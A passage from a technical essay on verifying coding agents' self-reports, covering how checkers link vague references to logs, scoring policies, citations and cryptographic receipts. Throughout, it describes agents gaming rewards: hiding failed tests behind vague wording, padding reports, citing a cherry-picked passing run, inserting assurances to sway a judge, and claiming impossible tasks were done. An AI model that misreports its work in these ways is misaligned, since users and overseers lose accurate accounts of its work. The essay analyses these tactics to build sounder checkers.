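Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this approach for systems made of several components. Their example was an image-captioning program in which one component detects objects and activities, another writes possible captions, and a third ranks them. Paid workers corrected the output of one component at a time, the researchers reran the rest of the system, and other workers rated the new captions. Correcting the ranking helped more than correcting the detection, which surprised the system's designers.

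Nushi and colleagues also found that correcting one component can make the final result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed it, the caption became less accurate, because the captioning component gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and mentioned a person instead. A checker could have a similar problem if its developers had tuned the judging step to compensate for bad links. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing corrections both separately and together.

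Researchers in two related fields have run versions of this test. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026), which covers linking names in historical documents to a database, replaced the model's choice with the right entry whenever that entry was on the candidate list. Accuracy rose by 7.7 to 23.3 points, depending on the collection and language. The candidate lists stayed the same, so the gain measures only errors in choosing from them. The right entry was missing from the list for 11.5% to 17.4% of the names that had one in the database.

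*Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn questions into database queries, which requires linking the words of a question to the right tables and columns. For four models from 2024 and early 2025, supplying the correct tables and columns raised accuracy by 2.8 to 8.3 points over the system's own choices. Even then, the best model got only 63.8% of its queries right, so most of its remaining errors had other causes.

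The result for agent reports could fall anywhere between these results. None of the studies of agent reports described so far has run the test, and a small test would be hard to interpret. At the invented rates above, hand-made links would correct only 4.4 verdicts per 100 claims, or about 22 in a test of 500.

Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the links. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that their system sometimes returned different verdicts for identical requests. Researchers should therefore also run the checker twice with its own links to see how many verdicts change by chance.

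The choice of logs also affects the result. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their fact-checker small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. For 34 claims, it wrongly answered that there was not enough information, although it had all the evidence for 33 of them. The judging model declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It reached a decision on each of the other 18, but automatic validation rules overturned it.

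Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points after the switch to the full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages. A test that used only short sessions could likewise make linking look like a minor problem. Long sessions with many similar files and repeated runs would better show how much harm wrong links do.

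## What to do when a reference cannot be resolved

Some phrases in a report can't be clearly matched to a file, command or log entry. Two annotators may disagree about what "that test" refers to, or agree that it matches nothing in the log. A checker still has to decide what to do with the claim, and the right choice depends on why the phrase couldn't be matched.

### Why a link fails

| Situation | Example | What the checker finds |
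|---|---|---|
| Several candidates fit | "That test now passes", in a report about two tests | two or more artifacts with similar scores |
| The artifact never existed | "The migration test passes", in a project with no such test | no match in complete records |
| The candidate list is incomplete | "I reset the local config", when a script made the change | no match in records with gaps |

A checker can detect the first situation from its own scores or by resolving the phrase several times and comparing the answers. The other two are harder to tell apart because the search finds nothing in either case.

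A missing trace is strong evidence against an agent's report only if the reported work would have left one. In an example from the documentation of veltiq's *groundtruth*, an open-source checker for coding agents, an agent reports adding a `rateLimiter` to `src/server.ts`, but only `README.md` has changed. Git would have shown a change to the server file, so the agent almost certainly didn't do the work. In the `npm install` case described earlier, the lack of a log entry confirming `package-lock.json` was weak evidence that the file was missing, because a successful installation normally creates it.

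The strength of this evidence can be calculated. Let *h* be the share of phrases that refer to something real, and *m* the probability that a real artifact is missing from the list. If an artifact that never existed never gets a match, then:

P(never existed | no match) = (1 − h) / ((1 − h) + hm)

With invented values of *h* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.02, the probability that the artifact never existed is 72%. If the relevant output is truncated and *m* rises to 0.3, the probability falls to 15%.

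The checker should therefore try to fill the gaps before reaching a verdict, for example by listing every test and searching deleted files. If the records are then complete, the missing migration test contradicts the claim, like the missing regression test discussed earlier. If gaps remain, the verdict is "undecided".

Some gaps are permanent. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of their 395 user-challenged claims (14%) because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

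### Six policies for one ambiguous claim

Suppose the agent had sent this report after the example session:

**Report C:** "I corrected the port and raised the timeout. That test now passes."

"That test" could be `test_login`, which passed at L4, or `test_invoice`, which failed at L7. Suppose the checker gives `test_login` a probability of 0.6 and `test_invoice` 0.4, without considering which one passed. The report's first two claims are true, so under the formula F/(T+1) the report scores 0.75 if the checker supports the third claim and 0.50 if the checker rejects it.

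| Policy | Result for "That test now passes" | Chance of a wrong verdict | Report's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest candidate | supported | 40% | 0.75 |
| Accept if any candidate fits | supported | 40% | 0.75 |
| Accept only if all candidates fit | unsupported | 60% | 0.50 |
| Weight by probability | 0.6 of a claim | – | 0.65 |
| Leave undecided and drop the claim | undecided | – | 0.67 |
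| Ask the agent | depends on the answer | depends on the agent's honesty | 0.75 or 0.50 |

Choosing the most likely candidate works well when it is much more probable than the others. At a probability of 0.95, the link would be wrong only one time in 20, but at 0.6 it would be wrong eight times in 20, and the verdict would look just as certain.

Accepting the claim if any candidate fits gives the same result here, but it would give that result even if the probabilities were reversed. This policy suits a first filter where false accusations are harmful and a person will check the work later. Requiring every candidate to fit suits claims that are dangerous to get wrong, such as a claim that a safety test passed before a deployment. A user can then rely on an accepted claim whichever test they think it refers to, but the checker will reject many true claims.

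Weighting is fair on average if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that phrases with a probability of 0.6 refer to the likelier candidate 60% of the time. The total credit for many such claims then matches the number that are true. This can be useful in a reward, but "0.6 of a claim" doesn't help a developer much in deciding whether to accept the work.

### Leaving a claim undecided

An ambiguous phrase doesn't always prevent a verdict. Bas van Fraassen developed a method called supervaluation in the 1960s, and Kit Fine later applied it to vague words. Under this method, a sentence counts as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

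| Claim | If `test_login` | If `test_invoice` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That test failed at first." | true | true | supported |
| "That test passed on its first run." | false | false | contradicted |
| "That test now passes." | true | false | undecided |

Supervaluation differs from the strict policy only when the readings disagree, in which case the strict policy rejects the claim and supervaluation leaves it undecided. Supervaluation also keeps some claims that Claimify would lose by excluding every ambiguous sentence. But it works only if the checker's list of readings is sensible, since including remote possibilities would leave almost every claim undecided.

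An undecided verdict is more useful with an explanation. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) argue in *DIS2DIS* that when people genuinely disagree about whether a claim is true, explaining the ambiguity is better than predicting a single label. They propose the task of editing the claim so that it states an interpretation the evidence clearly supports. For Report C, that edit would be "`test_login` now passes", which could hide the failure of the billing test. A checker should report both that the claim is true of `test_login` and that it is false of `test_invoice`.

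The *groundtruth* checker has a similar category for unclear claims. When a coding agent finishes its turn, the checker extracts claims from the agent's summary by looking for signals such as file paths, code names and words about tests. It then uses fixed rules instead of a language model to compare the claims with the agent's tool calls and Git's record of changes. It labels a claim "verified" if it finds supporting evidence, and "unsupported" only if the claim is definite and it finds none. It labels ambiguous claims "review", along with claims such as "fixed the timeout bug" that the changes alone can't confirm.

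The program shows claims marked "review" to the developer and doesn't count them as failures. veltiq explains that false alarms lead people to uninstall such tools, so the rules let doubtful claims through rather than risk flagging correct ones. In an optional strict mode, unsupported claims block the agent's turn. The `failOn` setting determines which verdicts count as failures in that mode, by default only "unsupported".

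A claim can still be labeled "verified" on too little evidence. The rule for claims about adding tests requires only that a test file changed or a test command ran. In the example session, "I added tests for the billing client" would pass because the agent ran tests, even though it didn't edit a test file.

### Asking the agent what it meant

The agent may be able to clarify what it meant, but it can also give whichever answer makes its report look correct. If the checker says that `test_invoice` failed and then asks which test the agent meant by "that test", the agent can answer `test_login` even if it meant `test_invoice`.

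Debates between AI systems have the same weakness. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 research at OpenAI on ways to get correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert. A dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range, or 5 and 7 for the upper one. Each answer is defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

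The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent and quote its answer. That version hasn't seen the challenge that follows, so it can't adapt its definition to fit.

A checker could similarly restore the agent to the point at which it finished the report and ask about several phrases without revealing any results. This would help catch inconsistent answers. But the restored agent would still have the log and know that `test_login` had passed, so it could choose the convenient test. Its answer would also come too late for a user who had already read the report differently. Requiring the agent to name the test in the report avoids that problem.

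An agent must also notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. Most of the evidence concerns unclear requests from users, which an agent has more reason to question than its own wording. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems, made by removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one.

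In their first replies, the agents' questions covered 77% to 87% of the main intentions that the user had left unclear, but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical requirements. In longer conversations, they recovered from 39% (CodeLlama-70B) to 95% (GPT5-Coder) of the missing requirements. The instructions encouraged all the agents to ask questions, so these results don't show how often they would have noticed the ambiguity unprompted. The agents are also from 2025 or earlier.

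Vague terms caused the most trouble. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems but only 9% of the ambiguous ones, and 7% of those with a vague term. Li and colleagues suggest that agents notice missing information more easily than a vague word. The phrase "that test" is vague, but the sentence containing it looks complete.

Asking too often is also a problem. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model sees five earlier coding sessions with the same user before receiving an ambiguous request. If the user has always used "normalize" to mean one particular formula, the model should use that formula without asking. It should ask only when the meaning is still unclear from the history. Similarly, a checker can consult the log first and ask only when neither the log nor the rest of the report identifies the artifact.

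### What the policies would teach an agent

If verdicts become training rewards, agents may learn to write reports to suit the policy. I infer this from the scores above, since Yang and colleagues leave training on this kind of feedback to future work.

Suppose an agent knows that `test_invoice` failed. Report C would score 0.75 if it ended honestly with "`test_invoice` still fails" and 0.50 if it ended with "`test_invoice` now passes". Under the policy that accepts any fitting candidate, "That test now passes" also scores 0.75, so the agent loses nothing by using a vague phrase to hide the failure.

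Agents could exploit a similar opening if the checker takes the most likely candidate. An agent could mention a passing test just before the vague sentence, so that the checker links the phrase to that test. With weighting, the vague claim scores 0.65, which is less than an honest report would score but more than a false claim about a named test. Agents would then have the most reason to write "that test" when the test they mean has failed. The phrase would refer to failed tests more often than the checker's probabilities suggest, so the weights would no longer be calibrated.

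Dropping undecided claims rewards vagueness when an agent is unsure. Suppose a report has *n* other claims, all supported, and the agent thinks a further claim has probability *q* of being true. If it names the artifact, its expected score is (n + q)/(n + 2). If it writes a vague claim that the checker drops, the score is n/(n + 1). Naming the artifact is better only if:

q > n/(n + 1)

With two other claims, the agent needs to be more than 67% sure, and with nine, more than 90%. The more supported claims a report contains, the more an agent gains by being vague about a doubtful one.

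The strict policy instead gives agents a reason to name their artifacts, because a vague claim scores no better than a false one. This is mostly desirable, but it can also lead to padding. If the checker counts "I read `config/app.yaml`" as a separate claim, an agent can raise its score by listing every file it opened. Six true claims of this kind would raise Report B's score from 0.50 to 8/10 = 0.80, even though the report would still contain the false claim about the billing test.

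Asking the agent afterwards what it meant is as lenient as accepting any candidate if the agent can choose its answer freely. When a phrase is vague, the agent can pick whichever reading makes its report true.

### Evidence from related training

The closest experiment on vagueness concerns image captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward in which a judge model compares individual claims in a caption with the image. A caption model could avoid errors under this reward by writing "possibly" or "A or B". The judge's instructions treat such hedging as an error when the image is clear, and the researchers added a further penalty to the reward *R*:

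R ← R × exp(−c × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here *n_amb* is the number of hedging phrases, *n_free* is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. A model trained with the penalty used 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words, compared with 1.75 for a model trained without it. The penalty therefore reduced hedging, but a comparison between two trained models doesn't show how much hedging the claim-level reward had caused. A count of hedging phrases would also miss "that test", which expresses no doubt.

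There is stronger evidence that models learn to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave long answers full credit for accuracy only if every claim was supported, and slightly penalized answers with little information. On questions about a supplied document, one version of their trained Qwen3-4B model raised the share of correct claims from 83.6% to 93.1%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

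Wang and colleagues saw overly brief or uninformative answers. They describe these as reward hacking, meaning that the model earned a higher reward without doing what the designers wanted. When they replaced the penalty with one based on the number of claims, the answers grew longer, but accuracy fell below that of the other methods they compared.

Two studies found that models rewarded for factual accuracy padded their answers. With one version of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model raised its scores by adding correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. Its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. A reward that combined factual accuracy with relevance raised this to 54.4%. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward called FactGRPO and found that its relevance term had little influence.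 About two-fifths of long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and answers with more of these claims received higher rewards.

A model can also learn to influence the judge directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates agents' environments by predicting what a terminal, website or other tool would return in response to an agent's command. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored these predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency.

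The simulator learned to insert assurances into the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both tactics raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The paper doesn't measure how large the effect was, and the simulator was predicting tool output, not reporting on its own work. But a statement like "everything now works as expected" in an agent report could influence a judge in the same way, especially if the judge can't tell which artifacts "everything" refers to.

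The Qwen team changed the reward so that part of it came from fixed rules that praise couldn't influence. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so praise there earned no reward. They also removed the simulator's reasoning from the judge's input. A report checker can similarly compare a claimed test result with the recorded result of the run and give no credit for general assurances.

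### Scoring undecided claims in a reward

The reward for an undecided claim can depend on why the link failed. If the agent's wording is ambiguous, the claim can stay in the total *T* and earn a small credit *u*, such as 0.2. Report C would then score 2.2/4 = 0.55. Because the total is the same whether or not the agent names the test, naming it gives a higher expected score whenever *q* is greater than *u*. So *u* sets how sure an agent must be before a specific claim has a higher expected score than a vague one.

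If the records are incomplete, dropping the claim is fairer, because clearer wording would not have resolved the reference. But the claim should not be dropped if the agent caused the gap, for example by cutting off the test output with `tail`. Otherwise, agents could learn to hide results that might contradict their claims.

Yang and colleagues propose a test that could expose a bad rule before training. It keeps the log fixed and compares an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much. For the example session, the three endings could be "`test_invoice` now passes", "`test_invoice` still fails" and "That test may now pass". If *u* = 0.2 and the hedged ending is treated as an ambiguous claim, the reports score 0.50, 0.75 and 0.55. Under the policy that accepts any fitting candidate, the hedged report would score as high as the faithful one.

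## Reports that cite the artifacts they mean

The checker wouldn't have to guess what a phrase such as "that test" refers to if the agent named the test. As it writes its report, the agent can attach a pointer to each claim, such as a file path or the identifier of a command run. The checker can then look up the artifact directly instead of searching for it.

### How Codex cites its work

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent cited files and terminal output in its reports. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) includes the instructions given to codex-1, the model that Codex ran on. The instructions require the agent to add citations to its final response, where relevant, if it has read files or used the terminal. A file citation gives the path and line numbers. A terminal citation gives the identifier of a chunk of output and the line numbers within that chunk.

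The cited lines must be directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation. The agent should prefer to cite files, except when it reports something like test results, which need a citation to terminal output. It must not cite earlier diffs or use a Git hash in place of a chunk identifier.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), OpenAI trained Codex to cite so that users could trace changes and check results. In early tests, Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. OpenAI then trained it in environments with missing files and similar problems, penalizing results that were inconsistent with its actions. On synthetic tasks of this kind, it correctly said it couldn't finish 85% of the time, up from 15%. That gain came from the new training, not the citations, and the addendum doesn't measure how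 often the citations are right.

The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a later model, has looser citation rules. A file reference needs only a path or even a bare file name, which several files may share, and the line number is optional. The prompt has no format for citing terminal output. The agent is supposed to summarize the important details instead, so a checker still has to find the run that the summary describes.

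### Choosing a form of pointer

| Pointer | Example | What it identifies | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and line | `billing/client.py:14` | a place in a file | edits higher up move the line, and a rename breaks the path |
| Run identifier | L7 | one execution of a command | the log may be lost or renumbered, and a long output may contain many results |
| Quotation with its position | L7, line 3, "1 failed" | exact words in one output | truncation can shift the position or remove the words |
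| Content hash | a fingerprint of `config/test.yaml` | the exact contents of one version | any edit changes the hash, and the contents are lost unless someone saved a copy |
| Commit | `3f9a2c1` | all tracked files at one moment | amending replaces the commit, and it leaves out untracked files and command output |

A path and line number are reliable only if the reader knows which version of the file they refer to. The original Codex instructions require the agent to commit all its changes, so the line numbers can refer to the final commit.

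Truncating tool output causes problems for quotations and line numbers. In the GPT-5.3-Codex guide, OpenAI recommends limiting each tool output to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and cutting the middle of anything longer. Suppose a test run prints 5,000 lines, and the agent sees the first 400, a notice about the cut, and the last 400. The final line is line 801 in what the agent sees but line 5,000 in the full output. The scaffold can prevent this mismatch by numbering the lines before it cuts them.

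OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends citing blocks of text in most systems, because line ranges are harder for models to get right. It also says the model should generally write only a stable identifier and let software supply the exact location. In a report, an agent could write "L7" and the scaffold could add the position, hash and commit, so the agent would never have to copy a 64-character hash. Unfamiliar citation formats cause more errors when most of a model's reasoning goes into the task itself, which is likely at the end of a long coding session.

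### Declared and inferred support

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of evidence tracing, classify the links in a session's record by origin. The scaffold records instrumented links, such as which call produced which output. A model or human annotator adds inferred links afterwards, for example by judging that an output supports a claim. The agent creates declared links when it writes citations. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a citation may not support the claim it accompanies.

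A pointer can identify both what a claim is about and the evidence for it, but the agent's word deserves more trust on the subject than on the evidence. If a report reads "That test [`test_invoice`] now passes", the claim is about `test_invoice`, because that is what the user will understand. But naming the test doesn't show that it passes. Separate pointers for the subject and the evidence, as in "That test [`test_invoice`] now passes [L7]", let the checker take the subject from the report and judge the evidence for itself.

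### Receipts that a program can replay

A report can attach a citation to the wrong claim even when the citation and the log are both intact. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents EC-Agent, a system that prevents such mix-ups by giving each claim a receipt. EC-Agent cites passages in source documents, not terminal output, but a scaffold could use the same method by saving each command's output as a document.

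Each receipt contains:

- the claim, its position in the answer and its hash;
- the cited passage's document, start and end positions, exact quotation and hash;
- a hash of all the recorded events up to and including the answer, in order;
- a joint hash that ties these parts to one run and one version of the sources.

With ‖ meaning that the parts are joined end to end, the joint hash is:

D = SHA256(label ‖ H_events ‖ H_claim ‖ position ‖ H_evidence ‖ H_run)

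SHA256 is a standard hash function, the label is fixed text that identifies the receipt format, and H_run covers the details of the run and its sources. To check a receipt, a program extracts the claim from the saved answer and the quotation from the saved document, recomputes every hash, and rejects the receipt if anything differs. This replay uses only saved files and took 1.3 milliseconds per run. A separate check, which took about 17 seconds, reruns the agent and compares the recorded events. The rerun would be less useful for coding agents because they rarely repeat a session exactly.

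Hu and colleagues tested the receipts by swapping parts of valid ones, such as the claim, evidence, run or document version. The full check detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. The table compares the full check with simpler records for four kinds of substitution.

| Record | Citation moved to another claim | Evidence replaced | Receipt moved to another run | Source version changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
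| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| Citation, log and shared run identifier | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Full receipt | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

A shared run identifier catches most swaps between runs but few between claims in the same run. An agent report usually contains several claims about one session, so a run identifier alone would not protect it well.

All of these substitutions took place after the system issued the receipt. If an agent cites L4 for "The billing test now passes" when it first writes its report, the receipt will be valid, because the claim, the quotation and the log are unchanged. The method also assumes that the scaffold recorded the session truthfully, since a hash can only reveal later changes.

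Hu and colleagues therefore evaluate support separately. They compared several tests on 384 pairs of claims and passages that human annotators had labeled.

| Test | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% |
| Word overlap plus checks for conflicts | 7.3% | 85.4% |
| Language model judge | 12.0% | 88.5% |

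The overlap test accepts a claim if the passage contains it word for word or has at least half of its words. The conflict checks also require every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and they reject a claim that replaces a word in the passage with its opposite, such as "before" with "after".

The overlap test suits ordinary prose better than terminal output. If `test_auth` counts as one word, "The auth test now passes" shares no words with `tests/test_auth.py::test_login PASSED`, so the overlap test would reject a true claim. A checker would do better to extract the test name and result from the output with fixed rules, and use a language model for claims the rules can't handle.

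### Training an agent to build its evidence

Receipts treat each claim separately, although many claims depend on others. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that connects its claims and evidence in a single graph as it works. In LEDGER, a model builds the graph afterwards by interpreting the session.

VeriGraph's graph grows in three ways. When the agent runs code, the system records which variables each new variable depends on. The agent calls `bind` to attach a claim to a variable, for example "Q3 revenue grew 12.3%" to a calculated growth rate. It calls `infer` to derive a new claim from earlier ones, with a stated reason. Once the agent has selected the claims for its answer, the system keeps only the parts of the graph that lead to them.

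`bind` works only on variables that exist, so every claim can be traced back to data. Jin and colleagues write that this check enforces provenance, "not semantic truth", so the agent could still attach "Q3 revenue fell" to a positive growth rate.

They first trained the model on about 36,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of three parts:

R = R_process + R_infer + R_outcome

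- R_process is the share of the agent's actions that ran without an error.
- R_infer is the average score of the `infer` steps. A verifier model gives +1 if the conclusion follows from the premises and −0.5 if it doesn't. With no such steps, this part is 0.
- R_outcome is a judge model's score for the answer and its supporting graph, as a share of the maximum. It is 0 if the agent never submits an answer.

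If an agent has made no inferences, adding one that has probability *p* of passing the verifier changes R_infer by p − 0.5(1 − p) on average. This is positive when *p* is above 1/3, so an agent can raise its expected reward by adding an inference that is more likely to fail than pass. R_process would need to change for coding agents, because if a failing test counted as an action with an error, an agent could raise its reward by running fewer tests.

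Jin and colleagues evaluated the trained 8-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. They also measured its grounding rate, the share of claims in its answers that the evidence it exposed could support, as judged by a language model.

| Training | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| No reinforcement learning | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome only | 65.35 | 76.46% |
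| No examples of complete sessions | 37.78 | 95.01% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with an ordinary Python tool had a similar overall score of 73.22 but a grounding rate of 73.57%. GPT-5.4 had the highest grounding rate among the other systems, at 78.52%. Most of VeriGraph's grounding came from the initial examples, since reinforcement learning added only 2.3 points. Rewarding only the outcome made both measures worse than using no reinforcement learning. The bottom row shows that a model can ground nearly all its claims and still do poorly on its tasks, so a reward for agent reports shouldn't depend on pointers alone.

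### When a valid pointer misleads

*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a tool that collects evidence from an agent's log for people reviewing its code. Every item cites a step, and a program confirms that the step exists and contains the quoted text, command or path, but it may not verify the claim drawn from the step. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar test for final reports, which must state the relevant condition and cite evidence that appears in that run's observations. Passing this test doesn't establish that every claim in the report is true.

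Some pointers lead to real evidence, but for a narrower claim than the one the report makes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin's startup in isolation, using a mock client. Startup finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A pointer to the test would have been accurate without supporting that assurance. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports state what an action established, which here was only that startup worked with a mock client.

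Evidence can also be out of date, as in the production deployment described earlier. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, gives another example. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

A checker can catch this with file fingerprints like Ghosh's, but comparing the whole repository would be too strict. In the example session, the agent edited `billing/client.py` at L6, after `test_login` had passed at L4. That edit probably doesn't affect the auth test, so the checker should compare only the files the test uses.

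Pointers also let an agent choose favorable evidence. Suppose it runs the same test three times on unchanged code, and only the second run passes. If the agent cites only that run, the pointer is valid and the output shows a pass. The checker can use the pointer to identify the command, then look up its other runs. But a checker given only the evidence behind the final claims, as in VeriGraph's trimmed graph, might never see the failures.

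Negative claims have no single log entry to cite. For "I did not modify `config/app.yaml`", the agent could cite matching hashes from the start and end of the session. These would show that the file ended up with the same contents, but the agent could still have changed it and then restored it. Matching hashes after every call would rule out changes that lasted from one call to the next. To check a claim such as "I did not restart the server", the checker has to search a complete log. A reward that credits only claims with pointers needs an exception for negative claims, or agents may learn to leave such claims out of their reports.

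### Reports A and B with pointers

**Report A:** "The auth test [`test_login`] was failing [L2] because the config [`config/test.yaml`] had the wrong port. I fixed the config [L3], and that test [`test_login`] now passes [L4]."

The checker can no longer mistake `config/app.yaml` for the config file the report means, `test_invoice` for the test it means, or the failing run at L2 for the passing run at L4. It still has to judge the causal claim the report makes with "because". The log supports that claim, since the error at L2 contains port 5433 and the test passed after the agent changed the port, but no single entry shows the cause.

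**Report B:** "The billing test [`test_invoice`] was timing out [L5], so I raised the client's timeout [`billing/client.py`, L6]. That test [`test_invoice`] now passes [?]."

The final claim is false, so no pointer can support it. The table shows what the checker would find for each pointer the agent might give.

| Pointer | What the checker finds there | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| L7 | a failed run | the result |
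| L4 | a passing run | the command, which names `test_login` |
| L5, quoting "41 passed" | a matching quotation | the rest of the output, which lists `test_invoice` as failed |
| None | nothing | a search for the latest run of `test_invoice` |

If the checker accepts any pointer to a passing run, citing L4 raises Report B's score from 0.50 to 0.75, the same as Report A's. To prevent this, the checker should look up the latest run by the test's name, whichever run the agent cites. The latest run is L7 in every row of the table.

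The agent could also write "That test [`test_login`] now passes [L4]" in Report B. The name would then match the run, and the bracketed claim would be true. But the previous sentence is about the billing test, so a user who skips the brackets would still be misled. To catch this, the checker has to resolve "That test" from the surrounding text and compare the result with the agent's pointer.
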